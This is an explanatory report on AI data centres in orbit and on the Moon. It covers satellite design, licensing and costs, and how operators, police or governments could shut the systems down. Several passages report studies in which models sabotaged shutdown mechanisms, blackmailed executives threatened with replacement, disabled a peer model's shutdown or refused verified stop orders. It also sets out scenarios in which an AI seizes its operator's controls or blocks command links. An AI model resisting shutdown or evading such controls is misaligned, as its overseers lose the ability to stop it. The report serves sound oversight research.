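# Shutting down and overseeing AI hardware in orbit and on the Moon

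## What computing hardware is going into space, and how is it built?

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, carrying computer chips that do work for users elsewhere. Several companies, including SpaceX and Google, want to run artificial intelligence (AI) on such satellites, and a few also want to put computing hardware on the Moon. So far they have put only small satellites into orbit, and the large ones are still at the stage of licences, drawings and calculations.

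These plans matter for AI safety because they put hardware out of easy physical reach. If other controls fail at a data centre on the ground, a technician can pull a cable, a utility can cut the electricity, and police can enter with a warrant. None of them can physically reach a satellite 600 km overhead. How much that would weaken people's ability to stop a misbehaving AI system depends on what the hardware is, where it flies, and how its operator (the company or agency that holds the command keys) communicates with it.

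### The orbits

Nearly all the planned satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. At 500 km, a satellite moves at about 7.6 km per second and circles the Earth in roughly 95 minutes. In most orbits at that height, it spends up to a little over a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce no power and it runs on batteries.

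A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of that darkness. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates the plane of a satellite's orbit around the planet. Engineers choose a near-polar tilt that makes the plane turn by 360/365.25, or about 0.99 degrees a day, the same rate at which the Earth travels around the Sun. The orbit then keeps a fixed angle to the Sun all year. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night, so sunlight reaches it from the side almost continuously. At lower altitudes, it still has short eclipses for some weeks around one solstice.

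This near-constant sunlight is the main attraction for data-centre builders. Travis Beals, who leads Google's space computing project, wrote in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) that a solar panel in orbit can produce up to eight times as much as one on Earth. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by Forethought, a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, gives a more cautious estimate of three to five times the output of the same panel at a good site on the ground. The estimates probably differ because they use different sites for comparison. Above the atmosphere, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 33 kWh a day, compared with perhaps seven in a sunny desert and four in a cloudier country.

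Builders also want to avoid delays on the ground. Forethought reports waits of up to five years for a grid connection in many US regions. It also cites an industry tracker's estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025. A satellite company deals with a few federal agencies instead of new local authorities at every site.

### One satellite, part by part

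The most detailed public design is SpaceX's. The company calls its planned network Starmind and the first satellite model AI1. Like any satellite, AI1 consists of a payload, in this case the AI computers, and a bus, which provides power, steering and communication.

The solar array is the largest part of each satellite. In October 2026 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that each one would carry panels of more than 250 kW, about a fifth more than the International Space Station generates, according to iXBT's *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026). Based on figures in New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, the deployed satellite would span 70 to 75 m, wider than a Boeing 747.

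This power feeds roughly one rack of servers. According to iXBT, the rack is Nvidia's Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. A rack of that class can run a large language model by itself, so a single satellite could in principle host a working AI system without relying on other satellites.

Nearly all the electricity that the chips consume turns into heat, and in a vacuum no air carries it off. Pumps push liquid coolant from the chips to a radiator, a flat panel that sheds the heat as infrared light. AI1's radiator has a published area of 110 m² and radiates from both faces. Whether that is enough follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

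P = ε σ A T⁴

Here P is the heat shed in watts, A the radiating area, T the panel's absolute temperature, σ a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴), and ε the emissivity, about 0.9 for a good coating. The panel has two faces of 110 m² each, so A is 220 m². Ignoring the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, the panel would have to be at about 48 °C to shed 120 kW and about 113 °C to shed 250 kW. The second temperature looks impossible for ordinary chips, because Forethought notes that GPUs begin to throttle at around 83 to 85 °C and puts the practical limit for the coolant at perhaps 40 to 60 °C.

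The mismatch probably arose because later accounts combined the new power figure with the radiator area of an earlier, smaller design. SpaceX showed that design in June 2026, with a computing load of 150 kW at peak and 120 kW sustained, as described in TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). SpaceX has since raised the power, so the final radiator will probably be bigger.

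The bus holds the remaining equipment, including thrusters, batteries and shielding against micrometeoroids. It is simpler in one respect than the bus of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. Musk explained in a video, covered by The Straits Times' *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data centre satellite*, that AI1 does without the elaborate antennas that Starlink satellites need to serve customers on the ground.

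AI1 would communicate mainly by laser, sending data to other Starmind satellites and to the Starlink network, which would relay it to ground stations. Commands would reach AI1 by the same route, with a radio link as backup, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026).

The speed of the laser links also limits what kind of AI work the satellites can share. Training a frontier model requires thousands of GPUs to exchange results at every step, and Forethought puts today's commercial links at 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, orders of magnitude too slow for that. Inference, which means running a trained model, suits separate satellites much better because each request can be handled independently. Early orbital data centres would therefore mostly do inference. Google hopes to loosen this limit by flying its satellites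 in tight clusters, where it thinks a pair of laser terminals could carry 1 to 2 terabits per second. Starcloud, an American start-up, has a longer-term plan to physically connect computing modules of about 40 MW each by docking them to a central spine.

### How many satellites make a gigawatt

AI companies measure their largest sites in gigawatts of electrical power. At 250 kW per satellite, the conversion is short:

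1 GW = 1,000,000 kW, and 1,000,000 kW ÷ 250 kW = 4,000 satellites

This is a minimum, because 250 kW is a peak figure. iXBT reports an expected average of 160 to 210 kW, and the June design's figure was even lower.

| Power per satellite | Satellites for 1 GW |
|---|---|
| 250 kW (peak, October 2026 figure) | 4,000 |
| 210 kW (average, upper estimate) | about 4,760 |
| 160 kW (average, lower estimate) | 6,250 |
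| 120 kW (average computing load, June 2026 design) | about 8,330 |

An orbital operator would have at least 4,000 separate machines, each with its own power supply and computers, whereas a ground operator would have a single fenced site.

Launching the 4,000 satellites would take something like a hundred flights of Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing. iXBT reports estimates of 30 to 50 satellites per flight, which makes 80 to 133 flights. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists 70 kW per ton, which gives a similar result, since a gigawatt would weigh about 14,300 tons and fill some 95 flights of 150 tons. In a less optimistic Forethought scenario, 1,095 launches lift roughly 4 GW, or about 270 launches per gigawatt. Nobody can settle the difference until SpaceX has built and weighed a satellite.

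### What has flown

Starcloud launched the first of the new American test satellites on a SpaceX rocket on 2 November 2025. Urbain (2025), in *Eyes turn to space to feed power-hungry data centers*, described it as the size of a refrigerator. It weighs 60 kg and carries one Nvidia H100, a GPU common in data centres on the ground.

China has more satellites in orbit. Its Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 operational satellites by May 2026 and had run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Forethought.

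Google followed on 1 October 2026 with the first satellite of Project Suncatcher, its research programme on AI computing in space. Google built the satellite with Planet Labs, an Earth-imaging company, and it launched as one of 130 payloads on a SpaceX flight, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. The satellite carries four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, and solar panels rated at around one kilowatt.

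The Google team spent about three weeks bringing the satellite into service. On 30 October the company announced that one of the TPUs had run Gemma 4, a Google language model whose weights anyone can download. The team sent up a prompt for a haiku during a pass over a ground station and received the answer as the satellite passed Svalbard in the Norwegian Arctic. They also asked the model to report on the state of the satellite's systems. The satellite has power for only one TPU at a time, and for only about 20 minutes at a stretch, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). Tests under heat and radiation come next.

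Both American satellites show that commercial AI chips can survive a launch and do useful work in orbit, at least for a while. They offer little evidence about whether a data centre would work there. Suncatcher's panels produce about 1/250 of the power planned for one AI1, and both satellites have had to shed far less heat than a full rack produces. SpaceX had not launched any Starmind satellites by December 2026. It plans to launch prototypes in early 2027 and begin series production by the end of that year.

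### What companies have licensed and planned

SpaceX holds the only American licence for a constellation of this kind. On 30 January 2026, it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, for up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the plan with conditions on 25 November, keeping the million satellites but narrowing the altitudes to between 500 and 1,002 km. Some satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. The second group would pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit, so not all of Starmind would have constant sunlight.

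SpaceX had asked the FCC to exempt it from the usual deployment deadlines. The FCC instead set four, which IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists:

- one satellite in service by 25 November 2033
- 100,000 by 25 November 2035
- 500,000 by 25 November 2038
- the full million by 25 November 2040

If SpaceX misses a deadline, the authorisation lapses. The licence runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working in orbit as the conditions require.

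The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris below 600 km, but the company must file a further application, with a final debris plan, before it deploys anything higher. It must also report every six months on close approaches, avoidance manoeuvres, and satellites retired or re-entered, according to Trading Center's *SpaceX, via libera FCC a 1 milione di satelliti per data center* (2026). Outsiders will therefore have a regular count of the hardware, but the listed duties cover traffic and debris, not what the computers are doing.

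The figure of one million satellites deserves little weight as a forecast. SpaceX had just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in space on the day of the decision, and it launched roughly 2,500 in 2025. If it only just met the 2038 deadline, it would have to add 250,000 a year to meet the next one. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* reports that Amazon, whose satellite business competes with Starlink, called the scheme a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", and that its Kuiper subsidiary petitioned against the application, as did the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The FCC rejected the petitions but did not rule on whether the business would be profitable, which is outside its remit.

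Starcloud has also proposed 88,000 satellites, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has proposed 51,000, according to the FCC chairman's *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026). Google is moving more slowly. It plans to fly two satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket is due to launch several larger Google satellites in the first quarter of 2029, each with about a rack's worth of computing, according to CNA's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029*. A New Glenn exploded in May 2026, and in October Blue Origin promised to have the rocket flying again by the end of the year, according to Mediasat's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites* (2026).

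When orbital data centres could matter depends mainly on launch prices. Forethought expects them to hold no meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, unless transformative AI (AI that greatly speeds up technology and industry as a whole) arrives first. In its model, one gigawatt of data centre capacity on the ground costs between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion over five years, depending on the power source. In orbit it costs $48.2 billion if a launch costs $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. All three orbital figures allow for chips that fail permanently, and the two lower ones also assume lighter servers. Costs on the ground and in orbit meet at a launch price of around $100 per kilogram, compared with roughly $1,500 today. To reach that price, SpaceX would have to fly each Starship about ten times. Forethought thinks this plausible within three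 to five years if development stays on track, and finds it credible that space could then take much of the new computing built in the 2030s, perhaps most of it.

Google's own target is less demanding and later, at about $200 per kilogram around 2035. Suncatcher's researchers estimate that SpaceX would need about 1,800 Starship flights to bring costs down as it did with its earlier rockets. Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026. By late November, SpaceX had caught a returning upper stage in mid-air at its Texas launchpad, a step towards reuse that it had not managed when Forethought wrote. The booster from the same flight had exploded the day before.

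## When does stopping an AI system depend on reaching its hardware?

People can stop an AI system on the ground in many ways, from typing a command to bombing the building. A command is usually enough, and someone can send it from another city. Whether AI is harder to stop in orbit therefore depends on how often people need the other methods and how well those work when a command fails.

### What people can do to a data centre on the ground

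The operator's own staff can stop a model fastest. A program on each server loads the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) into the chips' memory and passes users' requests to the model. Staff can revoke the access keys so that no requests get through, shut down the program, or lock the file of weights. Most servers also contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets staff switch the server off remotely even when its main software no longer responds.

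A utility can disconnect a data centre within seconds by opening breakers at the substation. The computers usually keep running, because batteries carry the load for a few minutes until diesel generators start, and the generators commonly have fuel for a day or more. Anyone trying to stop the site from outside also has to block fuel deliveries or wait for the fuel to run out. Some new AI sites generate their own electricity from gas, so the utility has little power to cut off. Someone inside the building can often stop the computers much faster, because many computer rooms have an emergency button that cuts all power to the equipment in the room, including battery power.

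Police with a warrant can enter a data centre and order the staff to shut the machines down, or open the breakers themselves. They can also take the equipment away, but a gigawatt of computing fills thousands of racks that weigh more than a tonne each, so cutting the power and sealing the building would have the same effect sooner. In an extreme case, a government could send soldiers or fire missiles. A data centre is an easy target because it is large, cannot move, and depends on outdoor transformers and cooling equipment. But a strike may kill people, and on another country's territory it could start a war.

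| Means | Who can use it | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software stop | Operator | Minutes to hours | Needs a willing operator with working controls |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, government | Seconds, then up to days of generator fuel | Backup or on-site power |
| Entry under a warrant | Police, with a judge's approval | Hours to days | Needs legal grounds and a site within the country |
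| Seizure of machines | Police, courts | Days to weeks for a large site | Number and weight of the racks |
| Military strike | A state | Minutes to days after the order | Deaths, escalation, permanent loss |

The times are rough estimates, except that the range for a software stop fits a case from June 2026.

### What already limits these means

All the physical means work on one site at a time, but a model is a file that can exist at many sites. A model with one trillion weights of one byte each is a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits), which a link of 10 gigabits per second can copy in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Police who switch off one building stop the model only if no other site has both a copy and enough chips to run it. For models with published weights, such as the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models that have run in orbit, nobody can find all the copies. A software stop can reach every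 site that one operator controls, so it often covers more sites than a raid would.

An orbital network would have even more sites. In an interview for the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *The AI Race Is Moving to Space*, data scientist Peter Beling argues that a network with a million nodes can route traffic around any that fail or come under attack. This rerouting would hinder an outsider who disables satellites one by one, but not an operator that can send the same command to all of them.

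Legal authority can also be missing. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) surveyed forty sets of AI rules and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. No American law written for AI lets an official halt a system already running. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents in a public database of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system.

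For deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, someone usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority to do so. For vehicles, robots and software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), the technical ability to stop them was mostly missing. The figures are only a rough guide because AI models classified the incidents and only reported incidents were counted. They suggest that many failures to stop AI on the ground have nothing to do with physical access to the hardware.

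### How people stopped AI systems in 2026

The clearest case of a government stopping a running AI service came on 12 June 2026. US officials tried for hours to persuade the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but failed. At about 5:30 p.m. they sent a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

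The stop took four and a half hours, and nobody had to enter a data centre. It was also easy to reverse. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access about two weeks later. The same steps would have worked if the chips had been in orbit, because Anthropic withdrew a service rather than disabling machines. But Anthropic obeyed the order despite disputing it, so the case provides little evidence about a company that ignores such an order.

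In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Defending a network in this way does not depend on where the attacker's chips are, but the attacking system can still attack other targets until its operator acts.

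### Whether models stop when someone tells them to

These stops did not need the model's cooperation, but researchers have also tested what happens when an operator tells a model to stop. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Perez recounts that, across more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic threatened models in a simulated company with replacement, and leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs.

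The wording of the instructions explains part of the Palisade result. Google DeepMind researchers argued that the models faced two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that the resistance disappeared when the prompt clearly put shutdown first. In a small replication by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted under Palisade's prompts but complied in all 100 runs under the clearer ones. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress since the blackmail tests. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic.

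Some newer models still misbehave in staged scenarios. In 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would let other models be shut down. In 99.7% of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had a friendly history, according to Fortune (2026). This would be a concern for an operator that used one AI system to switch off others.

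The newest test, from October 2026, uses ordinary work instead of a dramatic story. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, cut each one off at ten different points, and inserted an order to stop. The model under test could then stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the order's digital signature, which shows whether the order came from the real operator. The study tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six versions of the order at each point, for a total of 63,000 trials.

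Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of trials on each of the three.

The results were much worse without the signature check, as the Terminal-Bench 2 figures show. The last column comes from a separate test, also without the check. In that test, the team hid a false stop order in a file or database result that the agent read during its task, and the correct response was to continue working.

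| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

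The signature check helps a model reject sabotage without distrusting genuine orders to stop. This matters particularly in orbit, where every order arrives as a message. But the check doesn't guarantee obedience. In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had learned that the order was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. When one order warned that the agent had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi rushed to apply its fix.

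Even a low failure rate would leave some agents running in a large orbital data centre. If an operator sent a stop order to one agent on each of the 4,000 satellites of a one-gigawatt data centre, a failure rate of 0.3% would leave about 12 agents running, and a rate of 11.7% would leave about 470. These estimates assume that the test results carry over, which is uncertain because the recordings were all of software work and the models were pursuing goals from their prompts, not hidden goals of their own. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending the order would count as fully compliant.

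More importantly, an operator can stop an AI system without asking it to stop. Perez explains that a model only produces text, which an ordinary program turns into actions. Whatever the model writes, the operator can stop that program by revoking its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connection. Refusal becomes a serious obstacle only if the AI system has gained control over the means of stopping it.

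### Five situations

Whether anyone needs to reach the hardware depends on who wants to stop the system and who controls it. Five situations cover the main possibilities.

(A) If the operator wants to stop the system and it obeys, physical access makes no difference. A signal takes about three thousandths of a second to travel 1,000 km, so a satellite with a working link can receive the order about as quickly as a distant building can.

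(B) The operator wants to stop the system, but it does not obey. If the model merely ignores the order, staff can end its program or cut the power to its rack remotely. If the system has also taken over the accounts and software that staff use for this, stopping it depends on physical access. On the ground, a technician can open a breaker by hand. In orbit, staff have to open the breaker by sending a signal, so the shutdown fails if the AI can block or override that signal.

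(C) If the operator of a system on the ground refuses to shut it down, police can enter the site and do it without the company's help. With a satellite, they need the command keys or the people who hold them, so they have to pressure the company through its staff, offices and ground stations. If the company holds out, police might be unable to stop the system because they can't physically reach it.

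(D) The operator no longer exists. An abandoned data centre on the ground tends to stop by itself because nobody pays the electricity bill or refills the generators. The landlord can also walk in and switch it off. A satellite's solar panels keep producing power without anyone paying for it. If nobody has inherited the satellite's command keys and no onboard timer shuts the computers down, they may run until a part fails or the satellite falls out of orbit. Physical access therefore matters more for an abandoned satellite than for an abandoned data centre on the ground.

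(E) The hardware belongs to another state. Even on the ground, outsiders usually have no peaceful way into a foreign data centre, and a warrant from their own courts has no force there. They can negotiate, impose sanctions, sabotage the site or attack it. Moving the hardware to orbit takes away little legal access, though it changes how they could use force.

### The argument over orbit

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that moving AI hardware to orbit would weaken governments even though their laws would still apply. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for authorising and supervising their companies' activities in space, so an American satellite remains subject to American courts and regulators. But officials also need a way to enforce court orders. On the ground, they can send troops or switch off a substation when a company defies an order. In orbit, Leicht thinks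 they could only shoot at the satellites or hope that the company still cares about court orders.

Leicht considers two emergencies. In one, an AI company that believes it is close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) stops responding to the government. In the other, the AI on the satellites stops responding to anyone on Earth. He thinks officials might do too little about a dangerous system because they cannot reach it, or destroy valuable satellites over a minor problem because they have no milder way to stop it. He therefore wants remote off-switches in place before large launches begin.

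Leicht also applies this argument to everyday politics. Today a county, a state or a foreign government can put pressure on any data centre within its borders through permits, taxes and control of the power supply. With computing in orbit, much of that influence would pass to the federal agencies that license launches and radio links, and to a handful of launch sites. Governments could still block new satellites, but would have less influence over those already flying. Ground stations would give them some, though Leicht doubts that it would last, because an operator could move to a backup site. All this assumes that orbital computing becomes cheap enough to replace much of the computing on the ground, perhaps in the 2030s.

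Vishal Sharma writes in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected" and that a court on Earth cannot seize an orbital server. The claim is most convincing for countries that neither launched the satellite nor host its operator. If a satellite holds Indian or European users' data, their regulators can fine the company, but they cannot physically inspect the servers, and the launching state has no treaty duty to enforce their privacy laws.

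Sharma's claim is too broad to hold for every government. He acknowledges that the United States keeps jurisdiction and control over American satellites, which is hard to reconcile with his description of a territory immune to states' "kill-switches". He also gives no technical reason why a satellite operator could not switch off its own computers.

Operators also lose physical access to hardware in orbit. Kumar Sokka, whose company Acre Security sells access control for data centres, says in TechRadar's *The moment infrastructure moves to orbit, that assumption disappears* that a repair which takes four hours on the ground could take three to six months in orbit. Most breakdowns don't make an AI system harder to stop, and some even help, since a broken computer does no work. But a fault in the off-switch, or in the radio that carries the command, could prevent a shutdown, and nobody can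 go up and fix it.

The opposing case is that, in practice, people can stop AI systems without reaching the hardware. Anthropic ended access to Fable with software after a legal order, and the distance to its chips would have made no difference. One person familiar with the order told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House." A large constellation would also have a known owner with a licence to protect and staff, offices and bank accounts on Earth, so the same pressure would work on that owner wherever the hardware was.

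Supporters of this view can add that early orbital data centres would mostly run models that companies had trained on the ground, and governments could still enter the sites where those companies train new ones. Even on the ground, raiding a building achieves less than it seems to when copies of the AI system run elsewhere. A satellite also has to communicate with Earth to serve users or break into computers there, so cutting its links could contain much of the harm even while its chips kept running.

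This case is strong when the operator cooperates, or resists for a while but still fears the law. The 2026 examples do not cover other situations. Companies may obey orders partly because they know the police could otherwise enter their buildings by force, and nobody can tell from the Fable case how much that knowledge mattered. The examples also do not show what would happen if an AI system had taken over its operator's controls. On the ground, a technician with a key to the building could still cut the power. In orbit, people would need a separate command path to the satellite's power supply that the AI could not block.

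## How is a data centre in orbit switched off from the ground?

An operator switches off a computer in orbit by sending the satellite a short coded message. Electronics on board check that the message is genuine and then open a switch between the power supply and the computers. Satellite companies send commands every day, and with a healthy satellite the process can take seconds. Shutdown is harder when some of the equipment involved has failed, or when the AI system that people want to stop controls some of it.

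### The path of a command

Staff or automated software in a control centre first choose a command from a fixed list. A command to cut the computers' power might take up a few dozen bytes. It contains the satellite's address, a code for the action, the number of the switch, and a counter that goes up by one with every message. Operators often require a second person to approve commands that could harm a satellite.

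Before the message leaves, the control system adds a tag that proves where it came from:

tag = MAC(key; counter, command)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, and nobody can predict it without the key. The satellite holds the same key, repeats the calculation, and discards the message if the two tags differ. A 128-bit tag has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so guessing the right one is not feasible. Each message also carries a counter number, which the satellite accepts only once, so an attacker cannot record a genuine command and send it again later. Operators usually encrypt the message as well to hide its content, but the satellite relies on the tag to reject commands from anyone without the key.

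In the traditional arrangement, a ground station then transmits the message by radio while the satellite is above the horizon. At an altitude of 725 km, a satellite circles the Earth in about 99 minutes and stays at least 10 degrees above a station's horizon for at most 36 of the 360 degrees of its orbit. A pass therefore lasts at most about 10 minutes (36/360 × 99), and the next usable one may be hours away.

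Laser links between satellites largely remove this wait. The ground station sends the command to any satellite in view, and other satellites relay it to the data centre. Light travels 20,000 km in about 0.07 seconds, so the command should arrive within a second or so, even with a delay at every relay.

When the message arrives, a decoder checks the tag, and the computer that runs the bus checks that the command makes sense in the satellite's current state. The computer then signals the power distribution unit, a set of switches between the power supply and the rest of the equipment. Many spacecraft also accept a few high-priority commands that simple circuits carry out without the bus computer, so that staff can still act if that computer crashes. The command to cut power to the payload would be a good candidate.

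A satellite like SpaceX's AI1 would probably need several such switches, because a 120 kW computing load draws 300 amperes at an assumed 400 volts, and engineers would likely split that current among several lines. If one switch stuck closed, part of the rack would keep running. The operator could then use the bus to turn the solar panels away from the Sun. Their output falls with the cosine of the angle, so panels that produce 250 kW when they face the Sun produce about 22 kW at 85 degrees, too little to run the rack once the battery is empty. Stopping the coolant pumps would also work, because the chips would overheat and shut down automatically, though some might be permanently damaged.

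Finally, the operator needs to confirm the shutdown from telemetry, the stream of sensor readings that a satellite sends to the ground. The best evidence is that the bus measures no current on the payload's power lines and that the chips and coolant then cool. A message from the payload's own software is weaker evidence, because the operator is trying to stop that software. If no telemetry arrives, the operator cannot tell whether the computers are off or the link is broken, and has to try another route.

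### SpaceX's laser and radio routes

Commands for SpaceX's Starmind satellites would normally travel through Starlink and arrive by laser, with radio as a backup. SpaceX describes this arrangement in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a 16 March reply to objections to its licence application.

The backup would use the Ka-band, a frequency range many internet satellites use. SpaceX requested 28.6 to 29.1 GHz for signals going up and 18.3 to 19.3 GHz for signals coming down, according to the FCC. It also asked the agency to waive, where necessary, the standard form's requirement to provide several technical details, including details of its command beams. The public record may therefore contain less about the command link than it would for a smaller system.

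SpaceX says the radio link can carry commands and telemetry, but that it would use the link only to troubleshoot the lasers on a particular satellite, and only until they recover. It made this promise to the FCC in response to competitors who feared interference. But people trying to stop an AI system might need the radio most while the lasers still work, for example if the system had taken over the software that routes laser traffic. SpaceX would presumably use the radio in such an emergency despite its promise.

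The radio backup works only if the satellite's command receiver is on. Engineers usually leave this receiver on all the time, because only transmitters cause interference. If SpaceX does the same, its staff could always try to send an order by radio. If the receiver instead stayed off until the satellite detected a laser fault, an AI system could block the radio backup by keeping the lasers running.

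Radio would also be much slower for a large constellation. The sample layout in SpaceX's filing includes rings of 11,131 satellites at altitudes around 725 km, which would put neighbouring satellites about 4 km apart. An operator could send a stop order to all of them within seconds over the laser network. Each ground antenna using radio would have to send the order to a few satellites at a time, because Ka-band beams are narrow.

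Suppose that an antenna needs 10 seconds to point at one satellite, send the order and receive confirmation. For the 4,000 satellites of a one-gigawatt data centre, the time is:

4,000 × 10 s = 40,000 s, or about 11 hours

Twenty antennas would need about 33 minutes, plus any wait for satellites to come into view. The 10 seconds are an assumption, but whatever the true figure, how quickly satellites can be stopped by radio depends on how many antennas SpaceX builds, and a backup meant for repairing single satellites may not have many.

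The radio link would also have little legal protection. SpaceX asked to use it on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", meaning it must not interfere with the band's primary users and cannot complain if they interfere with it. The FCC has restricted another company's backup more tightly. In April 2026 it let AST SpaceMobile, which is building a satellite network for mobile phones, send emergency commands on five narrow channels in an amateur radio band. The company may do this only when no other frequencies are available, for at most 24 hours per emergency, and through five named ground stations outside the United States, according to ARRL's *FCC Approves Limited Emergency Use of 70 cm Band by AST SpaceMobile* (2026). These limits are a sensible way to prevent interference, but an operator that had lost its main link might need more than a day to regain control.

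SpaceX has a good record of controlling satellites in normal conditions. It told the FCC that it had more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience, over 10,000 working satellites, and only one inactive satellite in orbit. The company's own count leaves out satellites that failed and have since burned up. Starlink satellites fly low enough that drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings down a dead one within a few years. In the sample layout, Starmind satellites would fly at 686 to 1,002 km, where dead satellites come down much more slowly and would accumulate.

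The Los Angeles Times reports that SpaceX has promised to release the satellites at a lower altitude and check that they work before raising them. For Starlink satellites, the check typically takes one to three days and the climb another 15 to 17. The check would be a good time to test the power switches and both command routes, because a satellite that failed would soon fall out of orbit.

### What "off" can mean

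A satellite can be "off" in several senses, and in some of them the AI system is still running. The times below are rough estimates because nobody has yet switched off a full-size orbital data centre.

| State | What keeps working | Time to reach it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job stopped | Computers, bus and links | Seconds to minutes | Yes, almost at once |
| Payload unpowered | Bus, links and thrusters | Under a second if abrupt, minutes if orderly | Yes, within minutes to hours |
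| Transmitter silent | Possibly everything else, including the computers | Seconds | Yes, if the receiver stays on |
| Satellite passivated | Nothing | Hours to days | No |
| Satellite deorbited | Nothing, because it burns up | Weeks to months with thrusters | No |

Stopping the job ends the AI program but leaves the computers on. The model's weights stay on the satellite's drives, so anyone who can log in can start the program again. This method also relies on the payload's own software, so it is a poor choice if the AI system may have tampered with that software.

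Cutting power to the payload works whatever the software running on it does. The model weights are lost from the chips' working memory, though copies remain on the drives, and nothing can run until the satellite bus restores power. The radiator is large enough to shed the heat of a full rack, so without that heat the coolant could freeze unless the satellite has heaters or a coolant that stays liquid in the cold. If engineers do not plan for long shutdowns, staff might delay a shutdown order for fear of ruining expensive hardware.

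Turning off the transmitter stops the satellite from sending anything by radio, but does not affect its chips. Even if the operator shut down the laser links too, the AI system could keep working in isolation. It could do little harm on Earth then, but the operator would receive no telemetry. If the receivers were also off, the operator could no longer send the satellite commands.

Passivation means removing the stored energy that could make a dead satellite explode. The satellite vents its remaining fuel and pressurised gas, disconnects the solar panels, and drains the batteries. SpaceX has promised to meet the "highest standards for passivation". Passivation stops the computers, but the satellite can then no longer avoid collisions, perhaps in a ring where its neighbours are 4 km away.

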